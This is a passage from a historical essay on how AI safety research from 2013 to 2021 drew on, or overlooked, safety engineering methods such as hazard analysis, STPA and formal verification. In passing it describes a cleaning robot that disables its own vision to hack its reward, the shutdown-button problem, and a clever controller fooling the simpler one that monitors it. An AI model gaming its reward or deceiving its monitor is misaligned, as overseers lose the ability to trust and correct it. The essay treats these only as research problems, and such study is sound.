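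Johann Schumann, who worked at NASA's Ames research centre, also traced problems to the specification. In MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), he guesses that any reasonably complex software has at least as many bugs in its specification as in its code. In his experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug.

Schumann's example was the system that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision. Leveson and others had specified and analysed it formally, yet two aircraft still collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. The pilots had received conflicting messages from the warning system and from understaffed air traffic control, and the airline had supposedly told its pilots to ignore warnings. Schumann thought that predicting what people do when they share control with a machine was still a big unsolved problem. System safety engineers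 also consider this problem part of their field. Leveson had therefore been mentioned on MIRI's blog by May 2014, but as a writer of formal specifications rather than as a system safety engineer.

Muehlhauser asked Schumann whether anyone had tested how much safer formal methods make a system. Schumann knew of no such tests and thought it would be very hard to run one without bias. The evidence that STPA works better than its rivals is also thin, so comparative tests can't be the reason MIRI preferred proofs.

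Gerwin Klein had led the team that proved seL4, the small central part of an operating system, correct. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. He told MIRI that a perfectly verified system can still fail if a part overheats or somebody drops it into a volcano. His other point was more troubling for people worried about superintelligence. If a system can do truly unexpected things, he said, nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do.

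Klein suggested using two controllers in autonomous vehicles. A complicated one drives while a simple, well-checked one watches and takes over if the vehicle leaves its safe limits. A safety engineer would be comfortable with this design, but Yampolskiy and Fox's worry about constraints would apply once the complicated controller was clever enough to fool the simple one.

John Fox's answer probably mattered most to MIRI, because he knew the existing safety methods well and agreed that they would not be enough for more advanced AI. In MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*, he said that HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard hazard analysis, was probably adequate for robots that do simple chores. But he saw no convincing reason to think existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent medical system, let alone of a more general AI.

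Fox was talking about guarantees. A method that can't guarantee safety may still help engineers find some of the ways a system could kill people, and Fox expected existing techniques to remain useful for specialised AI.

### Mars probes and verified cores

Muehlhauser tried to connect MIRI's problem to safety engineering. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) transcribed, he compared building a safe AI to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts of such a robot, prove properties of others and add spare hardware, because failure is so expensive.

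Yudkowsky thought the comparison might help people who didn't know what goes into verifying a computer chip. But he thought AI would be harder, because a superintelligent system would face conditions unlike any in which people had tested it. It would also rewrite itself, and one bad change could permanently alter its goals. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, doubted the analogy because Mars probes benefit from having so little around them in space.

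Three months later Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked again. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Muehlhauser had once drafted a pitch called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", which presented AI safety as a problem of reliable software. Some people disliked it because they expected it to attract work of almost no value. He still had hopes for this kind of engineering. He could imagine an AI whose central decision-making component was verified code, perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, surrounded by unverified modules. He even suspected that automatically generating programs from specifications might prove more useful than decision theory.

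Steinhardt agreed and recommended working up gradually from existing systems. Muehlhauser answered that a self-improving AI looked like a different kind of problem, since its makers couldn't just test it, turn it off, tweak it and test it again. The missile engineers had raised the same objection to fly-fix-fly.

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser came closest to hazard analysis when they discussed specifications. Steinhardt said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its formal requirements, but that finding requirements that match what people actually want was much harder. When Muehlhauser asked whether much had been written about this, Steinhardt said no and suggested Daikon, a tool that infers a program's likely rules from its behavior when run.

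Safety engineers had been writing about a related problem for decades. The insulin pump's low-glucose rule, for example, came from a hazard analysis. That rule is written in English, not formal logic, so Steinhardt was right if he meant only formal requirements. Still, neither man in this summary mentions the engineers whose job is to find such rules.

### Fifty-six references and two standards

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the mathematical problems that MIRI would work on. How should an agent reason about a world that contains the agent itself? How should it assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove? The later, retitled version of their agenda has 56 references, which sort roughly as follows:

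| Field | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and self-reference | 18 | Probabilities for logical statements, agents that prove facts about their successors |
| Decision theory, game theory and statistics | 12 | Causal reasoning, the prisoner's dilemma |
| Superintelligence | 12 | Its likely behaviour, its dangers, and how to give it goals |
| AI and computer science | 10 | Theories of learning, computer chess, evolved circuits |
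| Government standards | 2 | Secure computers, safety-critical software |
| Moral philosophy | 1 | What to do when unsure what is right |
| Literature | 1 | Edgar Allan Poe on a supposed chess-playing machine |

Some entries could go in another row, but none would fit in a row for hazard analysis. The word "hazard" occurs once, in the economics term "moral hazard". MIRI published 14 of the works itself, under its present or former name.

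None of the nine interviewees wrote any of the works on the reference list. Three of those works come up in the interviews: a 1994 paper on making software agents safe, and two on probabilities for logical statements. Muehlhauser mentioned each of the three in a question, and nothing on the list came from the specialists' answers.

The two standards come closest to safety engineering. Soares and Fallenstein cite them together to support their remark that people often use formal logic when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. The American standard concerns computer security. The British one, Interim Defence Standard 00-55, mandates formal methods (Bradley 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*), so it is a method citation for formal verification.

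Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a companion standard on hazard analysis, 00-56, in the same year, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. The agenda doesn't cite 00-56. The guidance for 00-55, *The Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), also has a section on hazard analysis, so anyone who read the whole standard would have come across the subject.

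In the interviews, engineers use proofs to check machines, but Soares and Fallenstein were thinking of an AI that would itself check the safety of its successor. That check might require something like a formal proof, which led them back to the obstacle from Löb's theorem that Yampolskiy and Fox had described.

They deliberately left ordinary program verification out of the agenda. They wanted problems that researchers could start on now, that others were neglecting, that would help with safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to future AI systems. They wrote that verification was "absolutely crucial" but already had a vibrant research community. MIRI gave a similar reason in a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute (2015): formal verification for near-future AI already received significant funding.

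The same reasoning would exclude hazard analysis, which had its own community. Soares and Fallenstein also thought most of the practical work would be difficult or impossible to begin without a working design, and an STPA analyst needs at least a sketch of one. A safety engineer who accepted their four tests might have written a similar agenda. The reference list in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is therefore weak evidence that they didn't know about hazard analysis. It is better evidence of what a newcomer to MIRI would go on to read.

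In November 2014 MIRI announced a guide to the textbooks and papers that newcomers should study (MIRI 2014). Soares wrote the guide, which replaced "Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers", a list that had started him on the way to becoming a MIRI researcher. *A Guide to MIRI's Research* was still available online in 2022, with only light updates since 2015.

### A theorem and a list

Platzer once saw a model of the European train control system in which the designers had chosen the braking point more or less at random, based on a few simulations. When the train went slightly faster, it crashed. A simplified version of that problem helps to explain why a mathematician might like formal verification and find hazard analysis unsatisfying.

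A train travels at a constant speed $v$ towards a point that it must not pass. Once it brakes, it slows at a rate $b$ and needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The controller checks the remaining distance every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and brakes if that distance is less than

$$v\varepsilon + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the distance is at least this much, the train can run on until the next check and will still have $v^2/2b$ metres left, which is just enough to stop. So if the train has room to stop at the first check, it has room at every later one, and it never passes the point.

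In a made-up example, a train travels at 50 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and has two seconds between checks, so its controller must brake with 2,600 metres left. If the designers settled on that distance after successful trials, the train would be dangerous at 55 metres per second, because it would need 3,135 metres and could overrun by 535.

A reader who has never seen a railway can check this argument, and so can a computer. Later researchers can add a hill or a second train and see whether the proof still works. The author also knows when to stop, because a theorem about a specification needs no more work once somebody has proved it.

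A hazard analyst would begin with the proof's assumptions. Wet leaves might halve the braking force, a maintenance crew might enter the wrong stopping point, or a driver might override the controller because the last five alarms were false. Any of these seems more likely to cause a crash than an algebra error. But the analyst can't prove that the list is complete. Although STPA's four categories cover every way a control action can be unsafe, the situations in each category come from the analyst's knowledge of railways. If another analyst thinks of a situation that isn't listed, the list was incomplete, even though a mathematician could find no false step in it.

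Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser that people tend to work on what they can evaluate. Someone trained in logic can evaluate a proof about self-modifying agents but would struggle to judge a list of scenarios about wet leaves or tired operators. This plausibly explains the preference, but it is an inference, since Soares and Fallenstein don't say why hazard analysis is missing.

The agenda includes the problem of how to give an AI preferences such that it shuts down when someone presses a button, but doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. That is a good question and a hard one, but a safety engineer would also ask who is standing at the button, what that person can see, and whether a manager would punish a false alarm. Researchers could have studied those questions in 2014 without a design for a superintelligent machine, so the lack of a design doesn't explain why the agenda leaves them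 out.

### Verification, validity, security and control

In January 2015, weeks after MIRI's agenda appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a broader research programme, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It divides the technical problems of safe AI into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. The first two correspond to Platzer's questions about building the system right and building the right system. Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is operating.

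A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made clear that the assumptions may be false, or that the system may meet the requirements and still do something people hate. Hazard analysts look for both problems, but hazard analysis isn't one of their four headings.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite several of the specialists Muehlhauser interviewed for MIRI. They cite Klein's work on seL4 and Kathleen Fisher's DARPA programme as signs of how far software verification had come, and Platzer on proofs about machines that act in the physical world. These engineers therefore entered the AI safety literature as authorities on proof, through a document with a wider readership than MIRI's agenda.

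Some of the money funded similar work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* describes a project to reduce the effort needed to verify AI-based physical systems. Platzer's group had already used KeYmaera to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a successor to the one involved in the Überlingen collision, and the analysis had taken considerable effort.

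## Machine learning researchers define accidents, 2016 to 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, put AI safety into terms that machine learning researchers already used. It described five problems that researchers could begin to test on existing systems. Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford student who had doubted Muehlhauser's comparison with Mars probes, was one of the paper's six authors.

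Programmers of a machine learning system write an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, instead of writing out the rules the system follows. A training program then adjusts the system until the score improves. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in a real or simulated environment, and the score is called the reward. If the formula leaves out something that people value, nothing in the training protects it.

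### What the authors had read

Dario Amodei, one of the two lead authors, had a doctorate in physics and had applied statistical physics to the brain before he moved into AI, as he explains in Wiblin's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). He then worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where systems that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans did terribly on accents or background noise. This was one of the things that first made him worry about reliability.

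He described his preparation for the paper to the risk researcher Seth Baum, in a conversation that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). He said that he had searched the machine learning literature, as any researcher would, and found work on several of his problems, but it was scattered and often tied to one application. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to stick to the kinds of system that people were already building.

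Amodei mentions no other body of work. Nothing he told Baum suggests he considered safety engineering and rejected it. He seems to have searched the literature that a machine learning researcher would normally search, and safety engineers mostly published elsewhere.

Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. He, Amodei and their coauthors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to show their colleagues that the worries of people like Bostrom included problems they could work on. By Amodei's account they succeeded, even with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had spoken out against long-term fears about AI.

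According to Wiblin's 2017 summary of Amodei's advice, the most natural way into AI safety was a doctorate in machine learning, though people could also switch from physics or computer science. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of the six authors, and a third researcher was about to join.

### An accident with a built-in cause

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make another machine learning mistake. They use looser definitions in the paper's abstract, where they attribute the behaviour to poor design, and in the overview, where they describe an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected.

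Safety engineers define a loss by its outcome alone, so a patient's death counts whether the software, the nurse or the hospital's purchasing department caused it. A definition of an accident that includes a cause covers only some of these deaths. Suppose a hospital buys an insulin pump whose dosing software learned its rules from data. An overdose is an accident if it happens because the designers rewarded the software for low average glucose. If it happens because a nurse covering two wards entered another patient's weight, it is still a loss, but nobody specified a wrong objective. The loosest definition might include the nurse's error, but none of the paper's five problems covers it or the manager's decision to give her two wards.

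Amodei gave Baum the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. He blamed a combination of the classifier and its training data, and thought the software should have detected that the images were unlike its training data and withheld a label. That would have been a good remedy, but an engineer investigating the incident would also ask who tested the software before release, whose photographs they used, and whether anybody could have delayed the launch.

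Amodei and colleagues expected systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, to have relatively little potential for harm, and they worried more about machines that control things directly. Their expectation is reasonable for speech recognition, but the warning system in the Überlingen collision also only made recommendations.

Dobbe's complaint about technical internals fits this definition well.

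### Five problems and a bucket of water

The authors illustrate their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | What the robot does | Where the mistake lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | The objective ignores the vase |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | The robot can score well by cheating |
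| Scalable oversight | Throws away somebody's phone | Asking people about every object costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Learning by experiment is dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Uses factory chemicals in an office | The training data don't match the place of use |

An STPA analyst starts from an action, such as giving insulin, and looks for situations that make it unsafe. The five problems instead follow the steps of building a learning system, which suits researchers because each step has its own techniques. Each problem also comes with proposed experiments. For side effects, a program would learn to move a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, and the researchers would see whether it learned to avoid obstacles it hadn't been told about.

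Amodei put great weight on this kind of experiment. He wanted to guess at a problem, test for it, see which part of the guess was right and try again. This resembles fly-fix-fly, the method that missile engineers had to abandon. A simulated robot can break vases repeatedly without doing any damage, but the resemblance becomes worrying when the robot operates outside the simulator.

The fifth problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still covers the setting in which a system is used, but only abstractly. The paper describes the factory and the office as two probability distributions, $p_0$ for training and $p^*$ for use, and discusses how a system could detect the difference. It doesn't address who sent a factory robot to an office, or whether anyone had warned that person.

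"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has no separate term for a hazard, but one of its examples comes close to the idea. In the example, a robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there. A safety engineer would call the bucket in that room a hazard, because the robot could stumble and spill water on the electronics.

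The engineer would write that state down and go on to look for others. Amodei and colleagues looked for a formula that would cover them all. One candidate was empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions $A$ could carry about the future state of the world $S'$:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Designers might subtract points from a robot that has a lot of empowerment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows why this wouldn't work. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot two options, to press or not to press, so it is worth at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A bystander who writes down everything the robot does gives it maximum empowerment, although the notes may hurt nobody. A robot that lost points for empowerment might even smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later.

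They wanted a formula because a robot in a large environment can disrupt so many things that its designers may be unable to name and penalise them all. Some lessons should also carry over from one system to another, since almost every robot ought to avoid disturbing the furniture. An analyst who lists hazards one system at a time gets less of that benefit.

But they didn't think a formula could replace extensive testing and "careful consideration by designers of the individual failure modes of each deployed system". That is close to a description of FMEA, but they cite nothing for it, so it counts as a mention on the three-level scale.

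### Counting 170 references

The table below sorts the paper's 170 numbered references. Each entry goes in one row according to the subject of the cited work.

| Category | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, accident theory, safety cases | None | 0 |
| Formal verification and reachability | 58, 75, 92, 93, 100, 101, 148 | 7 |
| Control theory and operations research | 20, 21, 73, 111, 164 | 5 |
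| Safe reinforcement learning | 22, 55, 104, 118, 153, 156, 159 | 7 |
| AI risk and alignment, including critics | 8, 12, 13, 14, 17, 27, 34, 36, 38, 42, 43, 48, 49, 50, 56, 57, 66, 67, 71, 85, 113, 127, 130, 142, 146, 154, 161, 165, 167 | 29 |
| Privacy, fairness, jobs, law and weapons | 1, 3, 6, 15, 16, 32, 33, 46, 52, 76, 119, 168, 169 | 13 |
| Security of machine learning | 19, 62, 96, 97, 108, 115, 149, 152 | 8 |
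| Looking inside neural networks | 105, 109, 112, 166 | 4 |
| Economics and econometrics | 10, 11, 63, 68, 69, 132, 133 | 7 |
| Economic sociology | 123 | 1 |
| Other machine learning, statistics and computing | All remaining numbers | 89 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Entry 21, a survey of ways to detect changes in signals, could go with statistics, and entry 17, on containing a powerful AI, could go with security. Entries 29 and 30 are the same work. Entry 145 seems to cite a review of a statistics textbook when the authors meant to cite the textbook itself. The top row would stay empty however the entries were rearranged.

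Entry 123 is the oddest. It is a chapter by Walter Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr called "Networks and economic life", from a handbook of economic sociology, and the authors cite it for the generalised method of moments, a technique for estimating some features of a statistical model without specifying the rest. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016), which Steinhardt was working on at the time, has almost the same sentence but cites J. L. Powell's chapter on semiparametric models in the *Handbook of Econometrics*. Both are handbook chapters from 1994, so somebody probably picked the wrong Powell from a list of search results. The mistake is harmless, but automatically sorting the references by discipline would wrongly suggest that the six machine learning researchers had read sociology.

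Of the 170 entries, 24 also appear in Steinhardt and Liang's bibliography, including six of the seven in the economics row. Econometrics is on the list largely because Steinhardt, one of the six authors, knew it. He had also co-written entry 148, one of the seven works on verification and reachability. If one of the authors had known fault trees as well as Steinhardt knew econometrics, the list would probably have included hazard analysis too. One author's reading is unusually easy to trace in this joint list, though a single paper can't establish that training determines citation.

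The zero in the top row is therefore evidence about the backgrounds six people happened to have, not about 170 separate choices.

The list's real link with engineering is in the row for verification and reachability. Reachability analysis finds the states from which a machine can still get back to safety. By the same calculation as for the braking train, a drone that is falling at 6 metres per second and can decelerate at 3 metres per second squared (invented figures) needs 6 metres to stop. A learning program can try any action while the drone has more height than it needs to stop, provided a trusted controller takes over before that margin runs out. Amodei and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for side effects and for unfamiliar data. Their method citations here are to two control engineering papers that set out the mathematics.

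### Why they stopped at verification

Near the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives a short paragraph to research on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls something physical. It praises the successful verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and also cites work on motorway traffic control. André Platzer, whom Muehlhauser had interviewed for MIRI, co-wrote at least two of the three papers cited there. The paper considers this work of limited help because it had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

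"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was right that formal verification is difficult for modern machine learning systems. Platzer could prove safety properties of a train because he could describe mathematically how it brakes. It is hard even to state the theorem that a cleaning robot never hits a vase, because nobody can define in logic what a vase looks like to a camera.

However, this is an argument against proofs, and a hazard analyst doesn't need a proof about the neural network. The low-glucose constraint on the insulin pump applies whether people wrote the dosing rules or a program learned them. Learned rules hardly change STPA's first three steps, but they make the fourth harder. In that step, the analyst has to explain how the software might break the constraint, and the best available explanation may be that the training data included few patients like this one.

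Amodei and colleagues don't say why they left out hazard analysis. They may have thought verification was all that engineers had to offer, and MIRI's interviews could have given any reader the same impression. They complained that researchers at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had also not focused much on modern machine learning, but they cited that literature far more heavily. Their reference list includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy.

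### Four strategies from engineering

Five months earlier, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) had brought some of the engineers' ideas into machine learning. Varshney worked in a department of mathematical sciences and analytics at IBM, and most of his references are to work on machine learning and its uses. He thanks Cynthia Rudin, who works on machine learning models that people can read, for asking him what he meant by "safety". Amodei and colleagues don't cite him.

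Kush Varshney answered Rudin with a definition from Niklas Möller, who had written about safety in a handbook of risk theory. Under this definition, safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. People face risk when they know the probabilities and can calculate the average harm. Epistemic uncertainty means they don't know the probabilities but could in principle find them out.

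Standard training deals only with risk. It looks for a model $h$ with the lowest average cost over $m$ examples,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $L$ is the cost of predicting $h(x_i)$ when the right answer is $y_i$. Imagine that one patient in 10,000 has a combination of symptoms that never occurs in the training data. A model could misdiagnose every one of these patients, and its error rate across all patients would rise by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

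Möller and Sven Ove Hansson had sorted the safety measures of many industries into four strategies, in a journal of reliability engineering. Varshney looked for a counterpart to each:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models that people can read, and drop inputs that don't cause the outcome |
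| Safety reserves | Build for more than the expected load | Train for the worst plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Design software that guides its users, and publish code and data |

Safety reserves translate most neatly. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designers don't know about the conditions of use. Varshney suggests choosing the model that minimises

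$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)},$$

where $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected cost under those conditions and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest that designers could have achieved had they known them. Suppose that 90% of the training data come from city hospitals and 10% from rural ones, with these invented error rates:

| | City | Rural | Average | Worst ratio to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
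| Best possible | 2% | 4% | | |
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 3 |
| Model B | 3% | 6% | 3.3% | 1.5 |

Standard training picks Model A because its average is lower. Varshney's rule picks Model B, which is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of hospital will use the model.

He also identifies a problem with the safe-fail strategy. Designers usually let a model decline to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. But where there were no training examples, the boundary itself is a guess, so a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. He would always have a person review cases with rare combinations of features.

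This scheme includes operators, whom the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems* omits. Varshney notes that people without specialist knowledge often run these systems and can cause harm by choosing training data badly.

Three of Varshney's 20 references are about safety in engineering, but none sets out a hazard analysis, so the paper counts as a mention on the three-level scale. That rating understates how much he drew on the field, because he adopted a whole classification and worked out what each part would mean for a learning system. However, the four strategies only deal with hazards that someone has already identified, such as the hydrogen that the airship's designers knew could burn.

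Later that year he expanded the paper with Homa Alemzadeh, who had just written a dissertation on the resilience of medical cyber-physical systems. Alemzadeh, Leveson and three others had studied 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots. They found that incidents often came from a combination of causes, such as a faulty instrument, something the surgeon did and the patient's medical history. Alemzadeh already knew the literature on accidents, as Steinhardt had known econometrics, so *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) could use accident data. It cited Leveson for the study of surgical robots, not for STAMP or STPA.

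Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe how the strategies were used in an IBM project to predict which employees would resign. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules. When they read the rules, they found that some depended on contracts that obliged staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real but would soon end, and an unreadable model might have kept using it. The team also sent unusual cases to a person, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. The project illustrates the strategies well, though a safety engineer might struggle to identify the loss involved.

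Other researchers adopted the scheme, and at least one of its terms changed meaning. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) sorts techniques for self-driving cars under Varshney's four headings to give machine learning scientists and safety engineers common ground. It judges inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrates on safe fail and safety margins. But it describes a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance on the road. For an engineer, a margin is spare strength, and more of it is better. By the paper's description, a car that performs much worse on the road than in training has a large safety margin. The paper clearly aims for a robust model, so only the definition is wrong, but an engineer who took it literally would try to widen the gap between training and road performance.

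### Engineers and AI researchers in the same room

Safety engineers and AI researchers began to meet at regular workshops in 2018. The first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) took place in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September. It was one of five workshops attached to that year's SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and the papers from all five appeared in one volume. Rob Alexander of the University of York, one of the organisers, advertised it to safety engineers by posting the *Call for Papers* on a system safety mailing list (Alexander, 2018).

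CPS-VO's *WAISE 2018* lists Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon, among the steering committee's members. The organisers invited papers on about thirty topics, including all five problems from *Concrete Problems*, sometimes combined with other subjects ("Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem"). The list also includes risk assessment, certification and safety standards, but not hazard analysis or safety cases by name. The workshop, held at a safety engineering conference, was thus using the vocabulary of machine learning researchers who had left out the engineers' methods two years earlier.

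That may have been tactful. The organisers wanted AI researchers to come, and people are more likely to submit when they recognise their own problem in the call for papers.

The sister workshop, SafeAI, was held among AI researchers instead, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) had editors from four European research institutions and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to organise the workshop, and CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers. Safety engineers heard about SafeAI too, because Gleirscher (2018) forwarded the call, headed *CfP*, to the same mailing list from York's group on high-integrity systems.

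The full programme, listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, shows that the mixing was only partial. Peter Eckersley gave the invited talk, on why an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function. Koopman and Frank Fratrik spoke about the range of conditions and events that a self-driving car has to handle, and Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore spoke about assuring requirements in machine learning. But general AI and automated driving had separate sessions, and no title mentions a hazard analysis. A team from IBM won the prize for best paper, for a way of detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks.

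A shared workshop programme is weaker evidence than a shared reference list, since people can attend only their own session. A better test would be to count how often later alignment papers cite the WAISE and SafeAI proceedings and classify each citation by its purpose.

The safety engineers gained a larger part in these meetings. John McDermid of York, who had spent much of his career on safety-critical software, gave the invited talk with Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli at a related workshop in Macao in August 2019. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists the talk as "Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems". By February 2020 he was one of eight editors of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*.

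## Leveson and Perrow enter AI safety writing, 2018 to 2022

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* reached alignment researchers because Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, recommended it to Rohin Shah. Shah wrote a weekly newsletter on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He enjoyed the book and gave his readers a long summary in August 2020.

### A summary without chapter 8

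Shah repeated Leveson's complaint about investigators who work backwards from an accident until they find a person to blame. One example was American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed in Colombia in 1995. The pilots had clearance to fly to a navigation point called Rozo, which their paper charts marked with an R. When one of them typed R into the flight computer, it showed a list that didn't include Rozo. The crew chose the first point on the list, and the aircraft turned towards that point and hit a mountain. The official report blamed the pilots. Leveson also blames the design of the automation, which used different names from the charts.

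He also explained why a more reliable machine can be less safe. A water tank made from stronger material should burst less often, but when it does, the water will be at a much higher pressure.

Shah covered roughly the first four chapters, which set out STAMP, and then skipped to the chapters on managing safety near the end, leaving out STPA, which is in chapter 8. He told his readers that an analyst identifies the constraints and the controllers and then reasons about them in some generic way, but he omitted the four ways a control action can be unsafe. A reader of the summary would have learned how Leveson thinks about accidents but not how to start an analysis. The summary is a method citation on the three-level scale because it points to a book that contains the procedure.

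Shah thought Leveson's ideas would help people think about AI's effects on society, which has the layers of control that her theory assumes. His example of a constraint was that AI systems should report potentially important new technologies to some committee. To develop this into an STPA, someone would have had to ask what the committee could do with a report, in which cases delaying a technology would itself be dangerous, and how the committee would find out about a system that hadn't reported.

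He expected less help with technical alignment, because a neural network is a fairly unitary system. He granted that an image classifier has some hierarchy, with edge detectors in the early layers and dog-face detectors in later ones. But researchers had no good way to describe or control such layers in an advanced system. That is a good reason not to draw a control structure inside the network, but a weaker reason not to draw one around it, because a network in training already has controllers, including the people who rate its answers and whoever decides that it is ready for release.

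Neither Shah nor the readers who commented on his summary tried STPA on an AI system there. One commenter, zeshen, thought the book went into too much detail for alignment researchers. This reader had come to the book through a course on machine learning safety and was open to engineering approaches, having written a post called *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*. But zeshen doubted that constraints could bind an artificial general intelligence, much as Yampolskiy and Fox had, and thought STPA might be somewhat relevant to the design of safety interlocks, devices that block an action until conditions are safe. Because the oil and gas industry takes safety very seriously and hadn't really adopted Leveson's methods, zeshen also questioned her criticism of older ones, which is a fair doubt given how few comparative trials exist.

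Under a LessWrong post about how factories became safer, another commenter called Leveson's methods revolutionary, said they had never seen anyone try to apply them to AI risk, and asked for a link to any attempt. In 2026, what seems to be the same person commented on an essay that applied Leveson's ideas to loss of control over AI. They were delighted, having hoped for years that somebody would do this, and linked to their old comment.

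Achiam was less patient. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes a 2021 statement in which he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made. He counted himself among those worried about existential risk and said most of them would reject his view. He may have exaggerated how deliberate the rejection was, since Amodei, for one, seems never to have considered hazard analysis. But Achiam's complaint is good evidence that by 2021 somebody inside a leading laboratory knew the older methods and was failing to interest his colleagues in them.

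### Normal accidents, from a vacuum cleaner to HAL 9000

Perrow's theory entered AI safety writing separately, through writers on governance and risk. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI governance, argued that even narrow AI applications often form part of tightly coupled, opaque networks, so their failures can spread before anyone notices or contains them. He applied the theory to a whole class of technology and drew lessons for regulators.

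*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) analysed particular machines using Perrow's work, Karl Weick's work on high reliability organisations, and later research that tries to reconcile the two. Robert Williams and Yampolskiy were both at Louisville. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had called for a new science of AI safety engineering ten years earlier without citing any existing work on safety engineering. They judged that only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures involved any malice, which gave them a reason to study accidents.

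Their analyst picks something that the AI controls and rates how tightly it is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are. A table, adapted from work by Shrivastava and colleagues, converts the two ratings into the risk of a system accident, meaning one that comes from the way parts interact:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
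| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The analyst also estimates how much damage an intruder could do with the AI's controls, how quickly the AI's outputs take effect, how well people can see what is happening, and whether they could correct it.

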